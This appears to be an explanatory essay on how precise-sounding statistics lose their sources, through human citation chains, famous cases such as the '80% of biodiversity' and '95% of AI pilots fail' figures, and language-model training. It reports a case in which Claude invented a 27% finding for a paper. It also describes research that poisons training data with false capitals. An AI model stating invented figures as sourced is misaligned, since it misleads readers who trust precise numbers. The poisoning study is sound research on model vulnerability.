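# How language models learn and repeat precise-sounding statistics that have no source

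## What a sourceless statistic is and how a model comes to state one

A sourceless statistic is a specific figure stated as fact although nobody can find a measurement that supports it. People repeated such figures long before computers could write prose, and scholars use terms such as "mythical numbers" and "the Woozle effect" for the habit. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now state them too.

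In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack had published in the journal *Climate Risk Management* in 2018. Claude answered that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, and gave its year as 2019. The paper is a qualitative study in which two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change. The researchers analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. Illingworth (2026) admits in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that only an author of the paper would have noticed the problem from the summary alone, because it was well written and a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. Illingworth has since found newer models much better and no longer gets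 references to works that do not exist, but still gets summaries that claim more than their real sources do.

### What counts as sourceless

A sourceless statistic can be true. Someone might one day run a memory experiment with poems and find a gain of 27%, but Claude's sentence about the 2018 paper would still have had no source.

A figure can also be wrong or outdated and still have a source. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who could look up her ten-year risk of breast cancer and get 2.1% from one website and 5.05399% from another. She can't sensibly believe both, but anyone looking for the mistake knows which calculators to check. The same paper puts the average lifetime risk of kidney cancer for US adults at 1.49%. Anyone who quotes that as today's risk is using a number from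 2011 or earlier, but the number can still be traced to its source.

An honest estimate is labeled as an estimate, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a count. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) describes experiments in which people saw a statistical model's forecast for an American football game. The forecast gave a best guess of 45 total points and a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

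A statistic is sourceless if a reader cannot trace it to its original source, meaning the study, survey or record that first produced it. A page that repeats the figure is not an original source, so a reader who follows a footnote to such a page must keep looking. A series of texts that each cite an earlier one is called a citation chain. The judgment that a statistic is sourceless is always slightly provisional because it rests on a failed search, and a lost survey may turn up in an archive.

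### How a model learns, and what it looks up

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Hundreds of news stories carried the claim that identity theft costs $48 billion a year, and a model that trains on enough of them will learn to associate that number with those words. The weights ordinarily contain no record of which page a claim came from.

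A pretrained model continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer post-trains it on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a grader can score. Post-training strongly affects how the model responds, including how readily it hedges and when it declines to answer.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. Software searches the web or opens a file and adds the text it finds to the model's input, along with the question. This doesn't change the model's weights. Assistants with web search work this way, as do those that summarise uploaded papers.

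A figure in an answer can therefore come from the weights or from a retrieved page, and an answer can mix the two without showing which is which. Even with a paper's text in its context, a model may fill a gap from its weights. Illingworth's post does not record whether Claude had the text of the 2018 paper or only its title, so the origin of the statistic is uncertain even in this well-documented case.

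### Inherited, fabricated and altered figures

An inherited figure is a sourceless statistic that a model repeats because it stood in the training text. If a model answers that identity theft costs $48 billion a year, it has copied its material faithfully, and the fault lies with the material. (A sourceless statistic can also reach an answer straight from a web page that a search turned up. In that case the model had nothing to remember, and the reader can open the page.)

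A fabricated figure is one that a model produces although no text it was given or trained on makes that claim. The number itself will be ordinary. "27%" must occur in a vast number of documents, but the model makes up the number's connection to a particular paper and to a topic such as memory.

An altered figure comes from a real measurement whose value, scope, date or meaning changed in the copying, so that the measurement no longer supports the version in the answer. Claude giving 2019 instead of 2018 is a small example. Changes of scope are harder to spot, because the digits can stay the same while the group they describe grows, as when a percentage of the patients in one trial becomes a percentage of patients in general. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, in which most of the models generalised more broadly than the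 texts did, though the Claude models stayed close to them. The comparison covered scientific conclusions as a whole and did not single out figures, but it seems likely that figures are overgeneralised in the same way.

The 27% looks like a fabrication, but if a web page claims that poetry improves memory by 27%, Claude may have learned the number there and attributed it to the wrong paper. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to sort model errors by origin, including HALoGEN, a benchmark that does this for many kinds of false statements.

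The sorting matters because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another. A developer can try to remove an inherited figure from the training text, or a reader can follow its citations back and find that they lead to no source. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much, since a falsehood repeated on thousands of pages can leave a model as confident as a truth would. A fabricated figure has no bad page to remove, but calibration and abstention would help. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and abstention is declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", when its confidence is low. The natural way to check an altered figure is to open the original source, which does exist.

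A retrieved page at least gives the reader somewhere to start. Illingworth asks the assistant for the original source of every number and the exact sentence that supports it, then opens the source, which takes about two minutes. Opening the source matters most because a model can also invent the source and the sentence.

### Why a precise number convinces people

Few readers take the two minutes to check the figure, perhaps partly because of the form of the number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, reports that people treat multiples of five as round, and that a speaker may call 52 "50" without misleading anyone, while calling 50 "52" can seem deceptive. Speakers also use round numbers when they do not know the exact one, and listeners usually take those numbers as approximate, according to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and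 written English*. By this convention, "27%" implies that somebody counted, while "about a quarter" would have shown that the figure was a guess.

When people give estimates, it is reasonable to take precision as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them tended to be more confident. Precision also carried information beyond the confidence people reported. A language model can break the link between precision and accuracy because it can write a two-digit number without any measurement, as easily as it writes a vague phrase.

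Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested in 2014 whether people take precision as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments. In the first, 187 undergraduates read ten questions with answers that other people had supposedly given, some precise ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"), and judged how confident each answerer was. They rated the people whose answers had more significant digits as more confident. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices, such as $60 or $63, and in later rounds the players chose whose advice to take. They preferred advisers who had given precise prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*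 notes that these findings concern how confident someone appears, so a charlatan can use false precision to look expert. Both accounts give the direction of the effect but not its size.

Those advisers were human, or the participants thought they were. It is less clear whether the effect also occurs when the adviser is a machine, and two sets of experiments found opposite results.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, started from the idea that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be as exact as the occasion requires and no more, so they assume extra digits mean something. They told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked them to guess what the retailer had paid for it. Half were told that the price came from a retailer. On average, those who saw the round price guessed a cost $8.20 below it, and those who saw the precise price guessed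 $4.70 below it. The other half were told that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops. Their guesses averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, which was not a reliable difference.

The effect also depended on how relevant the number was to the guess. In a second study, participants read that the basketball player LeBron James, ranked fifth, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The decimal raised their guesses for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%, but had no reliable effect on guesses for the player ranked 108th.

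Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, ran five studies on product recommendations from artificial intelligence and found that precise figures led people to rate the information more highly and made them more willing to act on it. This conflicts with the account above, under which a reader should disregard a chatbot's decimals because a program has no intention to communicate. Trust explained part of the effect in three of the five studies. The strength of the effect also depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the product.

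The most likely reason the two results differ is that Zhang and Schwarz's program only fetched prices and displayed a progress message, whereas a recommendation at least resembles advice. A present-day assistant writes in full sentences and seems even closer to a human speaker. This explanation is a guess based on the experiments' designs, and neither experiment used such an assistant. In any case, readers do not seem to be sceptical to begin with. Cognitive scientists at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are.

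More digits do not always make a number more believable. Witteman and colleagues sent 3,422 adults to a mock kidney-cancer calculator that gave each of them a lifetime risk of 2%, or a nearby value with one, two or three decimal places. The whole number was the most believable. Between 7% and 10% more participants rated it highly believable than gave that rating to the decimal versions, although the difference in average scores was tiny. People also remembered the whole number better, and decimals cut the odds of recalling the risk even approximately by 30% to 39%. The result fits Zhang and Schwarz, because the number came from a calculator rather than a person.

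It also suggests that "precise" can mean either that a figure sounds counted or that it has decimals, which make it harder to read. A figure such as 27% is precise only in the first sense. Even so, a reader who repeats a precise figure from memory may well change it. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that people who read news stories with round numbers later came closer to the true values than people who had read the precise ones.

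Among human speakers, giving a precise number raises the speaker's standing slightly. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, had people rate a speaker on seven-point scales after a short remark about travel times. In the larger of their two experiments, with 810 participants after exclusions, speakers who said "forty-nine" minutes averaged 5.16 for qualities such as confidence, intelligence and trustworthiness. Those who said "fifty" averaged 5.06, which was not reliably different, and those who said "about fifty" averaged 4.90. The precise speakers also came across as less likeable. The exact number beat the plain round one only when the speaker was trying to persuade someone, by 5.23 to 4.98. So an explicit hedge lowers a speaker's ratings more than rounding does, and an unhedged "25%" in Claude's summary might have convinced readers nearly as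 well as 27% did.

The presence of a number may matter as much as its digits. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that numbers suggest measurement and calculation, and hence an expert. The University of Oregon's *Communicating numbers boosts trust in climate change science* reports that researchers at three American universities found that people trust and share social media posts about climate change more when the posts contain numbers. Numbers do not always help, however. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasts in numbers with forecasts in words. For unlikely events, numbers helped the forecaster's credibility when the forecast proved inaccurate and hurt it when the forecast proved accurate. For likely events, they made no difference.

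*The intentions of information sources* found that participants more often judged an incorrect report false when its number was specific than when it was rounded. Oppenheimer similarly told InvestmentNews that more specific answers are easier to get wrong. A sourceless statistic is largely protected from being judged false in this way, because there is usually no true value to compare it with.

Admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people less likely to follow advice. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons compared a best guess alone with the same guess plus a range. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to follow the advice with the range. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that vague remarks that a number "could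 be higher or lower" made people trust its source less, but a numerical range did not. However, the ranges in Gaertig and Simmons' studies came from real data, such as past results and betting odds, while a language model that can invent a statistic can also invent a range for it.

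## How figures lose their sources in human writing

A guess can become accepted as fact without anyone lying. Someone makes a rough estimate, or measures something narrow, and states the result with caveats. A second writer cites it without the caveats. Later writers cite the second writer, whose sentence is easier to find and use. A sceptical reader who then checks the figure finds it in dozens of places and takes their agreement as confirmation, even though every copy comes from the same sentence.

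Several terms describe parts of this process, and people often use them loosely.

Max Singer, a founder of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, coined "mythical number" in his 1971 essay "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers". People accept a mythical number as the product of research or careful selection, although nobody knows where it came from and nothing substantiates it. The term applies however the number arose, whether from an official's guess, an extrapolation from a field that looks similar, or a prank. Later writers have adapted Singer's title, as in Jack Shafer's "The (Ongoing) Vitality of Mythical Numbers" (2006), which challenged the $48 billion figure for identity theft.

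One way figures lose their sources is the Woozle effect, in which writers widely cite a source for a claim it does not adequately support. The name comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet follow the multiplying tracks of an imaginary animal around a clump of trees until Christopher Robin points out that the tracks are their own. Beverly Houghton applied the name to research on domestic violence at a criminology conference in 1979. A year later Richard Gelles used it for findings that lose their qualifications as others cite them. This had happened to his own small-sample study, which other writers had presented as if it applied to a large sample.

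A well-known medical example is a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had examined the records of hospital patients and concluded that addiction to narcotic painkillers was rare among those with no history of it. Researchers had counted 608 citations of the letter by 2017. Writers increasingly used it to suggest that addiction was also rare among patients who took the drugs at home, whom Porter and Jick had not studied.

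Weiner and Hala, at the Vera Institute of Justice, searched the literature on human trafficking from 1990 to 2006 and found 114 estimates of how common it was, in 45 publications. Only one of those publications cited original research. Stransky and Finkelhor warned readers on the first page of their own report not to cite any of the estimates in it.

In circular reporting, information seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. Forged documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger passed between intelligence agencies in this way before the 2003 war, and a US official later described "the same bad information coming in different doors".

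Citogenesis is circular reporting through Wikipedia. Randall Munroe named it in his webcomic *xkcd* in November 2011. Somebody adds an unsourced claim to an article, a journalist repeats the claim without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the journalist as the source. In 2009, somebody entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the release year of the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated the year in 2011. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the wrong year was hard to remove because the BBC is normally considered reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a television station, described the mix-up in 2019. They could have caught the error by comparing dates rather than checking the cited source's reputation, because the Wikipedia edit came before the BBC article.

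### What repeated misprints reveal

All of this depends on writers who cite works without opening them, and few people would admit to that in a survey. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) estimated indirectly how common it is by examining misprints in references to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. One physicist working from the paper itself may well mistype the page number, but 78 are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, so most of them probably copied the reference from somebody else's list.

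The estimate follows from a simple count. Call the total number of misprinted citations T and the number of distinct misprints D. Each distinct misprint has one originator, so the other T − D citations are repeats, which Simkin and Roychowdhury treat as copied. They give the D originators the benefit of the doubt and assume that these people consulted the paper. The share of citers who did so, R, is then:

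R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This is generous to the originators, because a person can also introduce a fresh misprint while copying. To allow for that, the two built a model in which each new citer comes across the paper in an earlier paper's reference list. With probability R the citer goes to the original, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. After N citations the expected number of distinct misprints is D = N × M. The total is larger because citers also pass on old misprints, and in the long run it settles at T = N × M / (R + M − M × R). Replacing M with D / N and solving for R gives:

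R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

A further correction lowers the result to 0.17. It accounts for a citation record that starts out correct and has not yet settled. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20% of citers read the original.

Some of the criticism of the paper's assumptions was fair. The paper put the odds of repeating a misprint by accident at one in 10,000, as if a slip could produce any four-digit number, but a slip in a single digit can produce only 36 wrong numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury's follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, instead assumed about fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. At those odds, a given misprint should appear about four times among 196, so chance might explain some of the small clusters but not the cluster of 78.

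Scientists also repeat their own mistakes. When the two researchers counted all repeats of a misprint by overlapping groups of authors as one, the total fell from 196 to 157 and the simple estimate rose to 29%. Some misprints appeared only in the citation database. The researchers checked 88 against the printed articles and found that 16 were correct in print.

D / T also ranged from 12% to 58% across twelve high-profile physics papers, with an average of 27%. Only famous papers collect enough misprints for the method to work, and scientists are more likely to find an obscure paper directly than through a reference list. Allowing for this, the follow-up put the share of readers in the wider literature at about a third. Simkin and Roychowdhury later added, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, that misprinted citations are less likely than citations in general to be of papers the citer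 has read, which also raises the estimate.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that someone who copied a citation did not read the paper. A physicist can study a paper closely and still copy the reference from a colleague's bibliography to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare, since before the internet copying a reference from a list took about as much effort as copying it from the paper, but they concede in the follow-up that they cannot prove it. There they state their conclusion more carefully, saying that 70% to 90% of scientific citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. A discussion on the website Slashdot, titled "Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite", turned an estimate about citations of famous physics papers into a claim about scientists in general.

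Writers copy content as well as page numbers. The follow-up describes a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, which two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a tiny sample, but a distorted quotation is closer to a distorted statistic than a wrong page number is. (A copied reference does at least lead to a real work, unlike the references that language models invent.)

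### How citations build authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single medical claim through the literature to study whether it was true and whether the cited work supported it, which misprints can't show. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper on the claim in the PubMed index up to October 2007. He found 242 papers, linked by 675 citations about the claim, and sorted the citations into supportive, neutral and critical.

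Ten of the papers mattered most because they had data on whether the protein was there. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, while a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, which Greenberg calls citation bias. This does not look like hostility to a rival group, because two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

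The next distortion is amplification, in which writers support a claim by citing papers that have no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths in the network. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Paths multiply whenever a new paper cites a well-connected old one, so the path count shows how densely the papers cite one another, not how many times somebody endorsed the claim.

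Greenberg's third category, invention, contains the steps that matter most for figures:

- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. One paper proposed that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the flat statement that they come before other damage.
- A dead-end citation leads to a paper that does not address the claim at all. Of 37 citations on the timing of the deposits, nine were dead ends.
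- Citation diversion changes what a cited paper found. (Greenberg lists it under invention in his glossary, though he describes it separately in his results.) One team had found no amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.
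- In back-door invention, writers cite conference abstracts as if they were full papers, so that a claim enters the literature without anybody having reviewed the methods behind it.

Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention.

Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true, and one claim from one area of medicine can't show how common the pattern is. A simulation strengthens his argument about cause. When he computationally removed the bias against critical content, five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar case, a network of 72 studies on cutting out lung tumours that have spread from bowel cancer. Supporters of the operation cited one another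 heavily, while an article that questioned it received two citations.

Both networks concern yes-or-no claims about medicine, so applying them to statistics requires a small extrapolation. A third network concerns a statistic. Researchers traced claims about how many physicians die by suicide, recording each as a "nanopublication", a single claim in computer-readable form. According to a reviewer's summary of the results in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, the network was split into disconnected parts, and the researchers could not identify a single primary source. Every chain ended in a text that made the claim without a reference, apparently didn't make the claim, or could not be obtained.

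### How often a reference fails to support the claim

Medicine has the best data on ordinary citation mistakes. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. They count any claim with a reference as a quotation, whether or not it uses the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. Minor errors include altered figures, as when one writer referred to "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

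The total also includes secondary quotations, which cite a text that only repeats a finding from another source. These made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that counted them. Baethge and Jergas note that secondary quotations also have high error rates.

Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total at 25.4%. The newer figure is lower because of a correction in how errors are counted, not because medical writers became more careful. Some of the underlying studies counted references instead of quotations, which inflates the error rate because a paper often cites the same reference more than once. The same correction lowers the 2015 estimate to 17.0%. Error rates have shown no trend since the 1980s.

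Individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The evidence outside medicine is more limited. *MyCites* cites a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not substantiate the claim at all.

A small risk of error in each citation adds up when citations build on one another. If every citation carried an independent 8% risk of a major error, a claim would pass through five citations in a row without one about two times in three (0.92 to the fifth power is 0.66). This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and the 8% covers medical claims of all kinds. It also leaves out figures that had no basis before anyone cited them.

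### "80% of the world's biodiversity"

For about twenty years, UN agencies, conservation groups and scientists repeated that 80% of the world's biodiversity lies in the territories of Indigenous peoples. Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) traced the claim in a *Nature* comment, *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*. Three of the thirteen authors identify as Indigenous, and they had discussed the figure with Indigenous leaders for years.

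They found no trace of it before 2002, when a paper for the UN Commission on Sustainable Development stated, without a source, that Indigenous peoples "nurture 80% of the world's biodiversity". Four more reports made similar unsourced statements over the next six years. In 2008 a World Bank report cited a source for the claim, a 2005 publication by the World Resources Institute. The World Bank report seems to have done the most to spread the claim among academics. The closest passage in the 2005 publication is about seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines that were maintaining over 80% of their original forest cover.

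The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization repeated the claim in 2009 but cited a different source, a chapter in the 2001 *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity*. The chapter divides the world's land into 136 ecoregions and reports that Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80% of them. An ecoregion counts if a single Indigenous people lives anywhere in it, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the region's wildlife is on their land.

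A careful reader in 2010 could therefore have found the claim in reports from two major institutions, each with its own reference, and reasonably taken them as independent confirmation. The reader would have had to open both references to learn that one was about forest in the Philippines and the other about a map.

The encyclopedia is the earliest possible origin that Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues could identify, but the link is a conjecture. The 2002 paper cites nothing, so its writers may have misremembered the encyclopedia or got their 80% somewhere else. The comment makes a stronger case that no measurement could have produced the figure. Biodiversity includes variety within species and among ecosystems, which nobody can add up into a single total. Counting species instead would not help much, because scientists have yet to describe millions of them and often don't know where the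 known ones live.

By August 2024 the researchers had found the claim in 348 documents, 186 of them peer-reviewed articles. *Nature* had printed it in a news article. One study in a leading journal raised the figure to about 85%. The film-maker James Cameron used the claim to publicise *Avatar*, and the fact-checking service GigaFact rated it true. Only a blog post and a footnote in a policy brief questioned it.

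Measured figures could replace it. A 2018 analysis found that Indigenous peoples managed or held rights over more than a quarter of the world's land, including at least 37% of the remaining natural land. Perhaps these figures spread less because they are smaller and take longer to explain.

The replies to the comment mostly concerned its effect. Shankland's (2024) *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity* accepts the research but objects to the framing, especially the published headline, "No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories". Proven Sustainable's *Far From "Baseless"* argues that the comment risks discounting good evidence of Indigenous stewardship. It also gives an even more precise version of the claim, in which the 80% is found on just 20% of the Earth's land.

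The worry about the headline is reasonable, since a hurried reader could take "no basis" to cover the whole case for Indigenous land rights. But the number was already hurting the people it was meant to help. *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found* (2024) recounts an argument that used it against them: if Indigenous peoples look after so much of the world's biodiversity, why are so many species declining?

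### "95% of AI pilots fail"

A figure about business use of AI spread within days, whereas the biodiversity claim took years. In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*. On August 18 Estrada (2025) covered the report in *Fortune* under a headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. *Forbes* and *Inc.* soon ran similar headlines, and by August 21 *Fortune* had published *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

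Hardly anyone could check the figure against the report. In a podcast episode about the figure, Wiblin (2026) says the report was not publicly available when the story began to spread widely, and the link led to a form that readers had to use to request a copy.

According to Wiblin's reading of the report, 60% of the organisations surveyed had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put a tool into use. The other 95% were therefore mostly organisations that had never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. Success required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a pilot that broke even counted as a failure.

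The confusion began in MIT NANDA's own report. NAFEMS, an engineering association, quotes a sentence from it stating that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", and Wiblin notes that the report misdescribes its own chart as showing a 95% failure rate. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, blames only the headline writers, arguing that they combined two separate claims: that about 5% of custom AI tools reached production, and that roughly 95% of organisations saw no measurable return. The 5% therefore refers to organisations in Wiblin's reading, to tools in Zava's, and to pilots in NANDA's own sentence. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) says the report has no data behind the 95%. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, could not find how the figure was derived either and,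 as Zava reports, asked NANDA to release the data or retract.

Wiblin divides by the right number, but his figure of a quarter is not a solid finding either. The percentages appear to come from 52 interviews, so 5% would be two or three organisations and 20% would be about ten. With three successes in ten pilots, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. Wiblin accepts that the study is too weak to teach anyone much about AI.

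The sample size is a clue to copying, like the misprints in the physics references. Estrada gave it as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while the report has 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues* also has 150 and 350. The simplest explanation is that one article copied the other, or that both drew on a common source other than the report, perhaps somebody at NANDA.

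The figure's meaning kept changing as people repeated it. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* repeats that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, with no caveat. NAFEMS writes that 95% of tools developed in-house never get beyond the pilot phase, although by Wiblin's reading most of the organisations never reached that phase.

Other surveys from the same year had very different results. Fortune mentions an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, and Zava cites a Wharton-affiliated survey in which about three in four business leaders saw positive returns. All these results could be correct, because abandoning a pilot, earning a positive return and showing a marked effect on profit within six months are different outcomes, which the word "fail" does not distinguish.

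The four people who wrote the report also had a stake in the result, because they were working on AI agents, the kind of technology it recommends as the remedy. Wiblin found no disclosure of this as a conflict of interest. When Zava looked for the original in September 2026, its old address led to the project's overview page, where readers still had to fill in a form to request the report.

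## How a repeated figure enters a model in training

The figures in the last section spread because writers copied one another, and a language model that trains on their texts learns from every copy. Pretraining works by reducing the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that really came next. For a whole text the loss is:

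L = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

An invented example shows how this treats a repeated statistic. Suppose that 60 pages in the training text say what identity theft costs per year, all in similar words. Fifty say $48 billion and ten say $16 billion. If the model gives 48 the probability p and gives 16 the rest, these pages add this much to the loss:

−50 log p − 10 log (1 − p)

The sum is smallest at p = 50/60, or about 0.83, so training moves the model towards producing the two numbers in the same proportions as they occur. Each page with 48 raises the model's score for 48 after that wording, and the increase gets smaller as p approaches 1.

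Now suppose that fifty research teams had each measured the cost, and that their results fell on ten different values, five teams to each. The lowest loss comes from giving each value a probability of 0.1. If fifty writers copy one guess instead, the lowest loss comes from giving that guess a probability close to 1. The formula has no term for where a sentence came from, so copying can leave a model more certain than measurement would. Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, which catches a press release posted fifty times but not fifty articles that state the figure in their own words. (Figures that appear only once are a separate problem, which depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once in the training data.)

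Errors that differ from one another do partly cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give half of the probability to the correct solution and half to all wrong solutions together. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size failed to filter them out, giving the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models did slightly prefer the correct solution when a different false rule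 spoiled only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that.

Earlier tests of this kind made models look better at filtering because they compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If half the answers in the training data are wrong, and they are split evenly among ten forms, each form appears only a tenth as often as the correct answer. The correct answer then wins every comparison even if the model has no preference for truth. A true statistic has the same advantage when writers misquote it in ten different ways, but this doesn't help a model reject a false statistic that everyone copies accurately.

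The experiment covered mathematics. False statistics are probably harder for a model to filter out than false arithmetic. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from thousands of other problems, but very little other text would help it work out what identity theft costs.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. They coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. An inherited figure is one example. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than its predecessor on these questions after pretraining, but much better after post-training. Post-training may work best for famous misconceptions that are widely corrected online, whereas hardly anyone had questioned the 80% biodiversity figure before 2024.

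Even a model that has learned the right answer can give the more frequent one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one illustration, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 such questions without web access. When they only had to choose a name, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

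Hu and colleagues explain this with a model of competing associations, in which the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ frequency of the wrong association / frequency of the right one

The full version also multiplies by how confidently each association leads to its answer. The result assumes that once the question has narrowed the choice to two candidates, nothing else in the question shifts the odds between them. It depends heavily on that assumption, which leaves little except frequency to decide between the candidates. None of the experiment's questions asked for a statistic, but the experiment still makes it plausible that a model could learn both the 80% claim and the measured figures for Indigenous land and keep answering 80%.

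### What planted falsehoods do to a model

Researchers test whether particular sentences cause an error by adding false statements to training text and comparing the result with matched training on true ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did this with capital cities. They continued training existing models on two versions of a corpus. Extra sentences about the target countries named the true capital in one version and a false one, such as Berlin for France, in the other. Everything else about the training matched, including the order of the sentences. The number of extra sentences per country ranged from 128 to 4,000 in the main comparisons.

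They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the true and the false capital after five different wordings. At a dose of 1,000, the eight models gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The test compared only two named cities, so it does not measure how often a model would write the false one unprompted. In single runs, two of the larger models reached 100% with just 128 sentences per country.

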